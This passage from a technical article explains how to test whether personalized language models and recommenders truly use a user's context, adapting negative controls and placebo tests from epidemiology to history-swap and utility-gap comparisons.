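# Placebo tests and negative controls for checking whether personalized models use a user's context

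## Personalized models, and how causal inference tests a claim by looking for effects where there should be none

A personalized model is a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, that adapts its output to a particular user based on information about them. This information, called user context, may be old emails, product ratings, a written self-description, or a list of numbers learned from any of these during training. A model whose output should change with user context is a preference-conditioned model. Developers usually support such a model by showing that it scores better with the context than without it. That is weak evidence that the model used the person's preferences, because a user's history also contains other information, such as the subjects they read about, how generously they rate, and what a finished answer looks like. Epidemiologists and social scientists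 have long faced the same problem with data on vaccines, drugs and policies. They sometimes address it by testing for an effect where it cannot exist. If the effect appears anyway, something other than the supposed cause is producing it.

### How a model receives a user

The simplest method puts the user's context into the prompt, the input that the model reads before it answers. *LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, is a widely used benchmark built around this method. Its seven tasks include tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing email subject lines. A user's profile consists of past inputs paired with the outputs that the user wrote or approved. In the headline-writing task, a profile holds 287 such pairs on average, and including them all in the prompt would take too much computation. A search step therefore selects the few items most relevant to the current request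 and adds them to the prompt. Other systems condense the history into a short written description. When a user has little history, some add records from other users, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes.

A personalized model can represent a user's history as learned vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of text. A network called an encoder compresses the history into these vectors, and the language model processes them like a few extra words at the start of the input. The system tested in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compresses each history into eight vectors of 768 numbers. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) splits its vectors into a part for the user's general state and a part that depends on the current request, and it also encodes when things happened.

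User-specific weights go further and change the model itself. Fine-tuning a full copy for every user is impractical, so most methods freeze the original weights and train a small correction. In OPPU (One PEFT Per User, where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning), the weights for user u are W₀ + s₁AB + s₂AᵤBᵤ. W₀ is the frozen original, AB is a correction that all users share, AᵤBᵤ is a correction for this user alone, and s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each correction. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Aplaud* that AᵤBᵤ requires 524,288 numbers per user for one typical weight matrix. Their own method reuses the shared correction and adjusts it for each user with 4,096 numbers, or 2,048 in a compressed version. A further user-specific term, which captures what the shared correction cannot express, adds 8,192.

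*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the methods differently. It places learned vectors under prompting and adds a separate class for methods that train the model with a user's preferences as the objective. For testing, the practical difference between written profiles and learned vectors is that an experimenter can delete a sentence from a profile but wouldn't know which of a vector's 768 numbers to delete.

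### How researchers score it

Many benchmarks compare the output with what the user wrote or answered. LaMP uses accuracy for tags and mean absolute error for star ratings. For generated text it uses ROUGE, which counts the words that the output shares with the user's own version. Word overlap is a poor guide to personalization. *PREF* (2025) points out that such scores, and even scores that compare meanings, are insensitive to who the answer is for. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) stresses that a reference text also covers only one of the many responses that would have suited the user.

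Other evaluations test whether a reward model can predict which of two responses a user chose. The model scores each response and is right if it scores the chosen one higher. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Two datasets supply many of these choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from many countries and links every rating to the rater's survey profile. Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), was the largest open multilingual preference dataset at its release, and it includes prompts that several people judged.

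Open-ended answers often have no reference or recorded choice to compare against, so a language model judges how well the response fits the user's context. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared such judges with human raters, who found 54.6% of personalized responses no better than the generic version. Every model judge gave higher ratings than the humans did, and the best reached a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings. Open-weight judges gave especially high ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes.

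### What else could explain a gain

In an invented example, Marta uses a news app, and her whole history is thirty football articles, most of which she gave four or five stars. The app's model predicts which of two article summaries she would prefer. It is right 60 times in 100 without her history and 70 times in 100 with it. Marta likes tactical analysis and skips transfer gossip, but the improvement may not come from the model learning this.

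The gains from a user's history could come from topic. If some of the pairs set a football summary against one about opera, any football fan's history would be enough to predict the choice. Romanova and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on a news-categorization task that LaMP has since replaced with movie tagging. A model with the user's own history beat the same model with a random other user's history by 10.1 percentage points. When the researchers removed the article texts and supplied only six category labels per user, the gap was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. Whether topic counts as a preference depends on what the developer claims. Topic may be all a sports site needs, but a developer who says the model has learned Marta's taste in football writing needs better evidence.

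If the app predicts star ratings, knowing how high she usually rates is enough to produce a gain. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, shows this with a small model. A user's rating is 3 + a + bx, where a is +1 or −1 (a generous or a harsh rater), x is +1 or −1 (a feature that the item has or lacks), and b is +½ or −½ (whether the user likes that feature). With no history, the best guess is always 3, and the average error is 1. A history with equal numbers of items that have and lack the feature reveals the user's mean, 3 + a. Predicting that mean every time halves the average error to 0.5, but because every item gets the same score, the predictor ranks liked items above disliked ones no better than chance. Gupta does not call this a flaw, since matching a user's scale can be useful, but the lower error does not show that the predictor knows which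 items the user likes.

A third possibility is a preference that nearly everyone in the population shares. Most readers may want the final score in the first line, and a model that learns this from many users' choices will do better on Marta too. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in video recommenders that learn how much weight to give images, sound and text for each user. One set of weights for all users delivered nearly all of the gain from this content, between 1.9 and 3.6 percentage points on three datasets. (The recommender still stored what each user liked; only the weighting was common to all.) In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a recommender that used written user profiles scored 0.542 at picking out an item the user had chosen, while a popularity ranking scored 0.697.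 On PRISM and Community Alignment, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split a reward model's preferences into a shared part and a part for each user. The individual parts did not reliably improve prediction, but this null result deserves some caution because, on artificial data with known individual tastes, the method matched only about half of the users to their own tastes.

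General quality is close to shared taste, but it covers what almost any reader would consider better, such as a clear summary over a muddled one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) built its test pairs from individual users' stated needs, and reward models that never saw a user profile still picked the right response 70–75% of the time. This shows that personal wishes overlap with common sense. The benchmark's developers attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences, though ordinary errors by the reward models would also leave a gap.

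The model may also stereotype Marta. From thirty football articles, it could infer that the reader is a young man and favour what young men click on average. That guess would be wrong about her but could still raise the score across all football readers. Li and colleagues cite many studies in which models given only demographic attributes produced homogenized and biased answers, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns of caricature.

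A less obvious explanation is a memorized user key. If Marta's earlier choices were in the training data, her history can work like a login name, letting the model identify her and reproduce the answers that went with it, regardless of what the history contains. Romanova and colleagues trained a model with each user always paired with the history of one particular similar user, a donor. Its accuracy was 0.789, against 0.794 for training with users' own histories, so a consistent wrong history worked about as well as the right one. When they then gave the donor-trained model the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 0.761. The researchers add that the model might instead have learned something from the donors' content, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

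Last, the history shows the model what an answer should look like. In LaMP's email task, a model with no history scored 0.379 on ROUGE. Adding one random item from all users' profiles raised the score to 0.473, and adding one from the user's own profile raised it to 0.486. The item from the common pool therefore gave about 88% of the gain from the personal one, probably because any example of a subject line helps. Movie tagging showed no such benefit. A random item from the common pool lowered accuracy from 0.468 to 0.442, while one from the user's own profile raised it to 0.497.

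### Negative controls

In 2010 the epidemiologists Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out a general method for detecting rival explanations of this kind. They borrowed it from the laboratory, where an experimenter repeats a procedure without the key ingredient. An epidemiologist usually cannot repeat past events without the vaccine, but can look for a comparison in which the vaccine could not have an effect.

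The method starts from an exposure (say, a vaccination), an outcome (say, death) and a suspected bias, often from a confounder, a common cause of both. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the newest guidance on the subject, restates two conditions set by Lipsitch and his co-authors. The control must lack the causal link under study, and it must be subject to the same sources of bias as the variable it replaces. If an association still appears, it points to the bias.

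For example, many observational studies found that older people vaccinated against influenza died far less often during the influenza season than unvaccinated people of their age. The vaccine may have saved them, or healthier people may have been more likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and used deaths outside the season as the control outcome. The vaccine could prevent few deaths when little influenza was circulating, so a lower death rate among vaccinated people then would suggest that they were healthier to begin with.

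| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated | Risk of pneumonia or influenza hospitalization, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the influenza season and a 44% lower risk during it. The apparent benefit was largest before the season, when there was no influenza for the vaccine to prevent. The bias before the season was big enough to account for the whole association during it. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses, the usual remedy, moved the estimates further from "no effect" in every period. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* also found a larger apparent benefit before the season than during it, among about 140,000 seniors in Manitoba.

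None of this proves that the vaccine did nothing. The control revealed the bias but can't reliably measure it. Correcting the estimate by dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would make the vaccine look harmful. The ratio for deaths also drifted from 0.39 to 0.74 over the year, so the bias probably did not stay the same size.

A negative control exposure for the same study might be a routine eye test (an invented example). Health-conscious seniors also get their eyes checked, but an eye test does not prevent influenza. If seniors who had one also died at a lower rate in winter, health-consciousness would probably be the reason. For a personalized model, the user context is the exposure and the score is the outcome. A donor's history could therefore serve as a negative control exposure, and the score on a request where the user's tastes are irrelevant could serve as a negative control outcome.

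A negative control must share the suspected bias, and this is the condition researchers most easily neglect. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) describes a study of a heart and kidney drug that raises potassium in the blood. Patients who stay on the drug get more blood tests, and more tests find more cases of high potassium, so a difference between the groups could come from testing alone. The investigators used bone fractures as their control outcome. But fractures bring patients to hospital whether or not anyone orders blood tests, so finding no difference in fractures doesn't rule out the suspected bias. Cholesterol, which also takes a blood test to find, would have been a better choice. The main outcome can sometimes serve as its own control. For example, researchers have compared covid-19 infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people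 during the first two weeks after the injection, before antibodies form.

### Placebo tests

Social scientists call the same idea a placebo test. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define it as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might be present if they fail in some relevant way. The researcher repeats the main analysis but changes either the outcome, the treatment or the population so that the true effect should be zero.

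The running example is a study of Russian television in Ukraine, which found that precincts with better reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties in 2014. Those precincts might already have favored those parties. The study therefore included a placebo treatment, the signal quality of Russian sports channels, which was unrelated to pro-Russian voting. It also examined a placebo population, Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the ground signal. Among them, news reception was unrelated to support for Russia. The placebo outcomes were traits fixed before the broadcasts could affect them, such as the share of Russian speakers in a precinct.

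The strength of the evidence from such a result depends on two probabilities: p₀, the chance that the test fails when the assumptions hold, and p₁, the chance that it fails when they do not. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the assumptions by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), and a failure multiplies them by p₀/p₁. If p₀ is 0.05 and the test is sensitive, with p₁ = 0.80, a pass raises the odds almost fivefold and a failure cuts them to a sixteenth. If the test is insensitive, with p₁ = 0.10, a pass raises the odds by only about 6%, which is very weak evidence. Eggers and colleagues note that researchers tend to present passes as validation even when the test had very little power.

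A related mistake is to compare whether each effect is statistically significant instead of comparing the estimates. Suppose the main effect is 3 points and the placebo effect is 1.5 points, each with a standard error of 1. At the usual threshold, only the main effect is significant. But the difference between them is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the estimates are independent, so the data do not show that the main effect is larger than the placebo effect.

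### Where a control can mislead

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, are more sceptical of the method than most who write about it. A negative control can miss the bias it should detect, or pick up a different one, such as measurement error, that does not affect the main result. Two biases in opposite directions can cancel, giving a falsely reassuring result of no association. No finite sample can prove that an association is exactly zero, and a small bias in the control may accompany a large bias in the main comparison. They conclude that researchers should judge the use of negative controls case by case.

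Bots and colleagues accept most of this and advise researchers to state in advance which bias they are looking for, in which direction they expect it to push the result, why the control shares it, and what result they will count as null. Published studies often fall short of this. In a review they cite of 184 papers that used negative controls, 43.5% did not name the type of bias, and only 4.3%, about eight papers, explained why the control should share it. It is also unclear how much adding more controls of this sort helps. If the controls disagree, averaging their results can produce an overall estimate of no bias even though some of them indicated bias.

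Another approach uses many negative controls at once, 37 and 67 in the two original studies, to estimate how much results vary around zero when there is no true effect. The main result is then tested against that spread instead of against a theoretical zero. For a personalized model, randomly reassigning contexts among users produces a comparable spread. This approach has a higher risk of missing real effects, and it depends on whether the chosen controls represent the biases affecting the main result.

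A null result can mean that the test was too weak, so a careful study also needs a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test should find. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls may work better than negative ones against errors that shrink estimates toward zero, such as misclassified data. Epidemiologists can create a positive control by taking an outcome that a drug does not affect and doubling its frequency among people who took the drug, which produces a true relative risk of 2. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with their recommenders, adding artificial user preferences of four strengths. Using several strengths is important because a test that detects a doubling of risk may still miss a 10% increase.

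## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare against

A developer who says that a model personalizes its answers may mean that the output changes when the user's context changes, that the output is better with the user's own context than with someone else's, that the context makes the model better than any model that works without it, or that the model has inferred what the user prefers and acted on it. Each claim needs its own comparison, because a model can pass one comparison and fail another.

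### Four claims and their contrasts

Let S(f, h) be the average score of model f on users' requests when it receives context h. The context can be the user's own history, a donor's, or a content-matched donor's. S(B) is the score of B, the strongest non-personalized alternative. D(h, h′) measures how much the output changes when h′ replaces h, for example as the share of answers that differ.

| Claim | Comparison | Contrast |
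|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the output changes with the context | A donor's history against a harmless rewording of the user's own | D(own, donor) − D(own, reworded) |
| Ownership: it matters whose context it is | The user's own history against a donor's, in the same model | Swap gap = S(f, own) − S(f, donor) |
| Utility: the context improves on the best model without it | The personalized model against B | Utility gap = S(f, own) − S(B) |
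| Preference: the model uses preferences and not a correlate | The user's own history against a content-matched donor's, on unseen users | S(f, own) − S(f, matched donor) |

Language models respond to almost any change in their input, so sensitivity to a particular change is easy to show and easy to misread. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is within chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

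The harmless rewording should change about as much text as the swap does. With a smaller model and two medical triage questions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 5–6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 13–14%. Swapping in a donor's history replaces nearly every word of the user's own, so the control should be a thorough paraphrase of the user's whole history. Counting flipped answers can also miss a real effect. In a test on biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing answer probabilities when the model provides them.

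Testing the ownership claim requires a score as well as a donor. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) shows a language model demonstrations from one human evaluator and asks it to predict that person's judgments. The control used the same model and the same type and number of demonstrations, but took them from other evaluators. The evaluator's own demonstrations gave better predictions for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. The advantage was negligible with one demonstration and grew with more, which the researchers took as a sign of genuine personalization. The advantage does show that the model picked up something specific to the evaluator, but this could be a habit, such as how often the person declares a tie. One model answered "neutral" in 0.1% of helpfulness comparisons without demonstrations and in 12.5% with them.

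The utility claim depends on B, which should be the best model the developer could have built without the user's context, given equal data and tuning. Deleting the history from a model trained to expect one makes B too weak. On LaMP's news task, Romanova and colleagues measured a gain of 4.8 points over a model with its history masked, but only 2.3 over a model trained without history. The evaluator should choose among several candidates for B using validation data, because the highest test score is partly luck.

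Suppose that the news app of Marta, the football reader, picks the right summary 70 times in 100 with her own history, 55 times with a random user's and 69 times with another football fan's. A separate model trained without histories is right 67 times. The swap gap with a random donor is 15 points, the utility gap is 3, and the contrast with the other football fan is 1. The first two are linked by simple arithmetic:

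swap gap = utility gap + [S(B) − S(f, donor)]

For Marta's app, the swap gap of 15 points is the utility gap of 3 points plus the 12 points lost when the model gets a stranger's history instead of no history. A model can therefore have a large swap gap mainly because the wrong context makes it perform badly. If that harm is large enough, the swap gap is positive even when the utility gap is negative.

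No single comparison can establish that a model uses a user's preferences. Swapping in context from a content-matched donor, another user with similar content, rules out topic as an explanation, but only to the extent that the evaluator matched on the right features. Testing on unseen users rules out memorized user identifiers. Planting a known preference shows whether the model can follow a preference at all.

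### What the causal terms mean here

A donor's history can serve as an imperfect negative control exposure. People share tastes, so the donor's history carries some information about the user, and the swap gap understates what the user's own history contributes. A negative control must also share the suspected bias, but a random donor's history does not. If the evaluator suspects that topic produces the gain, the donor must have read about the same topics as the user. Eggers and colleagues' general rule for placebo tests is to remove the effect of interest and change as little else as possible.

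A request to which the user's context is irrelevant, such as asking Marta's app to convert miles to kilometres, is a negative control outcome. If including Marta's history improves unit conversions, something other than her preferences must be causing the improvement.

A sham treatment for a personalization test gives the model no user context and tells it to write as if it knew the reader. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes the medical counterpart, a brain-stimulation experiment in which some participants wore electrodes with no current and another group received no intervention. Some people in the no-intervention group still changed in how accurately they responded, so improvements among the treated participants had to be interpreted cautiously. In a personalization test, if a judge rates the sham responses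 as highly as those written with the user's context, the ratings probably reflect tone.

The choice of comparison also determines which effect the experiment measures. Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine. Comparing it with water adds the effect of everything else in the coffee, and comparing it with sitting quietly also adds the effect of drinking any liquid. For a user's history, a content-matched donor corresponds to decaf, a random donor to water, and no history to sitting quietly. All three comparisons are legitimate, but a developer who compares with no history and attributes the whole difference to the user's preferences is also counting the effects of the history's other content and of having any history at all.

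### Why swapping a history does not isolate preferences

An evaluator controls what the model reads, so they can send the same request to the same frozen model twice, once with Marta's history and once with a donor's. Apart from random variation between runs, the difference in score is the causal effect of replacing one text with the other. Epidemiologists can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. They also usually can't decide who gets vaccinated, which causes most of their trouble with confounding.

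But the developer's claim is about Marta's preferences, which the evaluator cannot swap separately from the rest of the text. Social scientists who use texts in experiments face the same problem. In an example from *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), participants read biographies of political candidates, some of which mention military service. The researchers can randomize who reads which biography, but they want to know the effect of one feature, military service, which a function g extracts from the text. They must also assume sufficiency, which means that any two texts T and T′ with g(T) = g(T′) produce the same response on average. Equivalently, they assume that anything else in the texts that affects readers is unrelated to the feature. The assumption could fail if one biography mentions military service and adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged.

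In a history swap, the feature being varied is whose history is used. Sufficiency would require topic, length and style to be unrelated to ownership, or to have no effect on the score. Marta's requests come from the same reading habits as her history, so her own history tends to match the topic of the request, while a random donor's often doesn't. Choosing donors at random does not fix this, because it only randomizes which stranger supplies the text. Although the swap gap is a sound estimate of the effect of the text, it poorly estimates the effect of her preferences.

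One remedy is to adjust for topic and style, or to choose donors who match on them, without also adjusting for the treatment itself. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether positive reviews make people buy a product. Researchers should compare reviews within a product category, since films and books sell differently. But if they adjust for a numerical representation of the whole review, they also adjust for words such as "loved" and "hated", which define the treatment, and positive reviews no longer have comparable negative ones. If the best possible classifier using the representation tells positive from negative reviews with error rate R, then at most a fraction R/α of the reviews have a probability between α and 1 − α of being positive, given their representation. With a 1% error rate and α = 0.1, at least 90% of the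 reviews fall outside this range and lack good counterparts. Neubrander and colleagues therefore remove the treatment-defining words before building the representation.

If evaluators pick donors by the similarity of their full histories, the donor most similar to Marta may also like tactical analysis and skip transfer gossip. Swapping in that person's history would then barely change the score, even if the model followed preferences perfectly. Matching on topic labels, or on text without the opinions and ratings, reduces this risk.

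Changing one line of a profile may also change what the model infers about everything the profile leaves out, so it is a less clean intervention than it seems when compared with changing the whole history. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, prompted a language model to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. At higher prices, the model also inferred that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. As prices increased, its simulated demand rose and then fell, whereas demand among about 1,000 human respondents sloped downward. Adding demographic details to the prompt only partly helped, and Gui and Toubia warn that details stated in the prompt become unnaturally prominent in the model's decision. Telling the model how the experiment varied the price worked better. In a user profile, changing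 "employed" to "retired" could likewise alter the model's guesses about age, income and health. The effect of the edit would then include those guesses, which are not preferences the user expressed.

### An audit of per-user weights in recommenders

The audit of video recommenders by Zheng and colleagues shows how far the swap gap and the utility gap can diverge. Systems that give each user personal weights for images, sound and text rest on the idea that some people choose a video for how it looks and others for its caption. The researchers rebuilt six versions on one shared backbone, so that the versions differed only in how they produced the weights. The backbone scores user u and item i as

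score(u, i) = pᵤ·qᵢ + bᵢ + Σₘ wᵤₘ sₘ(u, i)

The learned vectors pᵤ and qᵢ describe the user and the item, and their product captures the user's general taste. The term bᵢ is a constant for the item, sₘ is the score from content type m, and wᵤₘ is the weight that this user gives to that type. The non-personalized alternative replaces wᵤₘ with a weight wₘ shared by all users but keeps pᵤ, so the audit tests only whether personal weights add anything.

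The component that produces the weights is called a head. The six heads were:

- a free table, with a separate entry for every user and content type
- a low-rank head, which learns eight numbers per user and converts them into weights
- an attention head, which computes the weights from pᵤ
- a small neural network, which also computes them from pᵤ
- a decoupled attention head, which reads a private user vector instead of pᵤ
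- a decoupled neural network, which reads a private user vector too

Every head started equal to the global weight, so any difference from it was learned. The main measure was pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model correctly orders two items the user was shown. The share of a video watched served as a proxy for preference. For the swap gap, the researchers froze the trained head and gave each user the weights of another, similarly active user. They averaged over five such draws and trained every version with five random seeds. The table shows the results on three short-video datasets, in percentage points of pairwise accuracy.

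| Head | KuaiRand-27K: utility gap | KuaiRand-27K: swap gap | Tsinghua ShortVideo: utility gap | Tsinghua ShortVideo: swap gap | MicroLens-100K: utility gap | MicroLens-100K: swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free table | −0.44 | +0.13 | −0.21 | +0.12 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Low-rank | −0.48 | +0.03 | −0.42 | +0.65 | −1.12 | +0.78 |
| Attention | −0.69 | +4.64 | +0.44 | +1.20 | −1.25 | +1.29 |
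| Neural network | +0.29 | +3.15 | −0.17 | +1.06 | −0.91 | +0.92 |
| Attention, decoupled | −0.50 | +0.02 | −0.70 | +0.43 | −1.55 | +0.88 |
| Neural network, decoupled | +0.26 | +0.01 | −0.69 | +0.68 | −0.89 | +0.34 |

On KuaiRand-27K, the attention head was 0.69 points worse than the global weight when users had their own weights, and 5.33 points worse when they received each other's. The 4.64-point gap between the two was therefore entirely damage from the wrong weights. A developer who ran only the shuffle would have called this head strongly personalized, because the gap is larger than the 3.61 points that all the content information added under the global weight.

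Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage to the architecture. The attention head computes its weights from pᵤ, which the rest of the score also depends on, and training fits the two to each other. Using another user's weights disturbs that fit, whether or not the weights reflect a taste for images over captions. When the head used a private vector instead of pᵤ, the swap gap fell to +0.02 and the utility gap barely changed. This explanation accounts for less of the swap gap on the other datasets, where the same change cut it by 64% on Tsinghua ShortVideo and by 32% on MicroLens-100K, leaving 0.88 points on the latter. On both, the model still depended on whose weights it received but did no better than the global weight.

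No head beat the global weight on every dataset and measure, and on MicroLens-100K all six did worse than it on all three measures. The neural network had the best result, a gain of 0.88 points on KuaiRand-27K in NDCG, which measures how near the top the model ranks the right items. Its decoupled version kept a gain of 0.26 points in pairwise accuracy with a swap gap of 0.01. Because this gain persists with strangers' weights, it isn't personal, and Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the extra parameters. The utility gaps were also negative for every head on data from a shop for baby products. The researchers tried two heads with a different backbone, and neither beat the global weight.

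The negative utility gaps are less certain than the lack of a consistent gain. All heads used the same training settings, but a table with thousands of free entries may need different settings from a single shared weight, so better tuning could have raised some of the scores. To check that the global weight was the strongest non-personalized alternative, the researchers tried only one larger shared model, which set the weights by item instead of by user and did worse. A better shared model would have lowered the utility gaps further. The audit used the researchers' own reconstructions, so it tests the weighting mechanism and not the published systems.

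### Why the shuffle must come after training

If the researchers had shuffled the users before training and kept that order, the shuffle would have had no effect. Suppose Marta, Ben and Chloe each have a row in the weight table, and the shuffle assigns Marta to Ben's row, Ben to Chloe's and Chloe to Marta's. Only Marta's viewing data then updates Ben's old row throughout training, so it becomes her row.

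More generally, let π(u) be the row that user u receives. If a table W fits the data without the permutation, then copying each row u of W into row π(u) of a new table W′ makes W′ fit equally well with the permutation. The two training runs should therefore reach the same accuracy, apart from random variation. An evaluator would find a gap of about zero and might wrongly conclude that it does not matter whose weights a user gets. After training, the rows no longer adapt, so moving Marta to Ben's row gives her weights learned from Ben's behaviour.

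A model can absorb a permutation of text histories too, if it learns to use each donor's text as a key for one particular user. This may be why Romanova and colleagues' model did almost as well when it trained with one fixed donor per user. Such a key can only work for users whose data the model was trained on. Drawing a new permutation at every training step would also prevent absorption, but the model would then learn to ignore the context, making it close to a model trained without histories.

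### What the planted preferences rule out

Zheng and colleagues gave each user an artificial preference by choosing a content type at random and amplifying its score by a factor α in both training and testing. They then used AUROC to measure how well the learned weights identified that preference, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
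|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | 0.571 | 0.698 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| KuaiRand-27K | 0.638 | 0.898 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| MicroLens-100K | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.896 |
| Amazon-Baby | 0.511 | 0.592 | 0.789 | 0.974 |

Detection improved with preference strength on every dataset, and the swap gap rose from 0.35 to 3.0 points. The researchers take α = 0.25 as the weakest preference they can detect and conclude: "Any natural signal weaker than this cannot explain the null utility result". This inference is backwards. If the audit can detect a preference of that strength, its null result is evidence against natural preferences at least that strong, but a weaker one could have been present and gone undetected.

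On MicroLens-100K, the weakest planted preference was undetectable, and the researchers use α = 0.5 as the limit there, where AUROC was still only 0.537. The free table's results are also more consistent with a small natural effect than with no effect. Its swap gaps of 0.11 to 0.13 points were about a third of what the weakest planted preference produced, and they were statistically distinguishable from zero on two of the three video datasets. The free-table head does not read pᵤ, so the architectural explanation for the attention head does not apply to it.

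The calibration used one random seed and tested only the free table, so the sensitivity of the other five heads is unknown. The researchers report how the planted preferences affected AUROC and the swap gap, but not the utility gap, on which their main conclusion rests. The attention head's results show that the swap gap and the utility gap can diverge. A direct check would be to train a global weight on the same altered data and find the weakest planted preference at which personal weights beat it.

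### Reading the two gaps together

Zheng and colleagues propose that developers report both gaps, and claim effective personal weighting only if the utility gap is positive and statistically significant on at least two independent datasets. With this much data, even a very small gap can be significant, as was the decoupled attention head's swap gap of 0.02 points on KuaiRand-27K. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how large a gap has to be to matter. In the table below, "yes" means the whole confidence interval lies above that minimum, and "no" means the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the minimum, the result is inconclusive.

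| | Utility gap: yes | Utility gap: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Swap gap: yes** | The user's own context helps, and the model beats the best general one. This supports a claim of useful personalization, but topic, rating level or a memorized user key could still explain it. | The model depends on receiving the right context but has no worthwhile advantage over a general model. The attention head on KuaiRand-27K had this pattern (swap +4.64, utility −0.69). |
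| **Swap gap: no** | The gain does not depend on whose context the model receives. Extra parameters or examples of the right format may explain it, or the donors may share the user's preferences. The decoupled neural network on KuaiRand-27K is a small example (swap +0.01, utility +0.26). | The test found no personalization large enough to matter. The free table on Amazon-Baby had this pattern (swap −0.03, utility −0.36). A positive control must show that the test could have detected an effect of that size. |

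## Giving the model another user's history

To measure the swap gap, an evaluator replaces each user's history with a donor's and checks how far the score falls. The test needs no retraining, so anyone who can run the model and has several users' histories can do it:

1. Freeze the trained model and score it on a set of test requests, giving it each user's own history.
2. Assign every user a donor by shuffling the list of users so that nobody keeps their own history. A permutation like this, with no fixed point, is called a derangement.
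3. Score the same requests again with the donors' histories, leaving the requests, the instructions and the model unchanged.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

A derangement uses every history exactly once, so the model reads the same histories in both runs and only their pairing with users changes. If the evaluator drew each donor independently, one unusually long or odd history could turn up several times and distort the result. About 37% of random shuffles of a long list give no user their own history, so the evaluator can reshuffle until one does. Romanova and colleagues did this and kept the same assignment for every model they tested, so that differences between models could not come from different donors.

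### Choosing closer donors

A random donor for Marta, the football reader, rarely matches the topics of her requests, so Romanova and colleagues also built donors that resembled each user more and more closely. They used a text encoder to turn each article into a vector, then averaged the vectors in each history. They measured the similarity of two histories by the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is 1 when the averages point the same way. Even random pairs of users had an average similarity of 0.834, so a rise to 0.9 is larger than it looks.

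The first step up is a similar real user. Giving everyone their nearest neighbour would break the permutation, because Ben might be nearest to both Marta and Chloe. The researchers instead looked for the derangement π that maximizes the total similarity

Σᵤ cos(cᵤ, c_π(u)), with π(u) ≠ u for every user u,

where cᵤ is the average vector of user u's history. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard software solves exactly. The solution raised the mean similarity to 0.900, although the worst-matched pair reached only 0.806. Similar users still differ somewhat in topic, which can inflate the gap. They may also share preferences, which can shrink it.

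Often no real user is close enough, so the researchers also assembled composite histories from several people's articles. For each user, they took the 400 articles in other users' histories closest to the user's average vector. They then picked six one at a time, each time adding the article that brought the selection's average closest to that vector. The composites reached a similarity of 0.948. But matching the average does not guarantee the same mix of topics. Six articles on the politics of sport might have nearly the same average as three on sport and three on politics.

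The strictest version also matches the category of each article in the composite to that of the user's article in the same position. Its similarity was 0.941, and a typical six-article history drew on 5.8 donors. Style and the choice of stories within a category can still differ, and a composite is not the record of any one person. It may also reproduce the user's preferences. A small gap against a composite can therefore mean that the model uses little beyond topic, or that the composite contains much of the information about the user that the model relies on.

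### The news-categorization experiment

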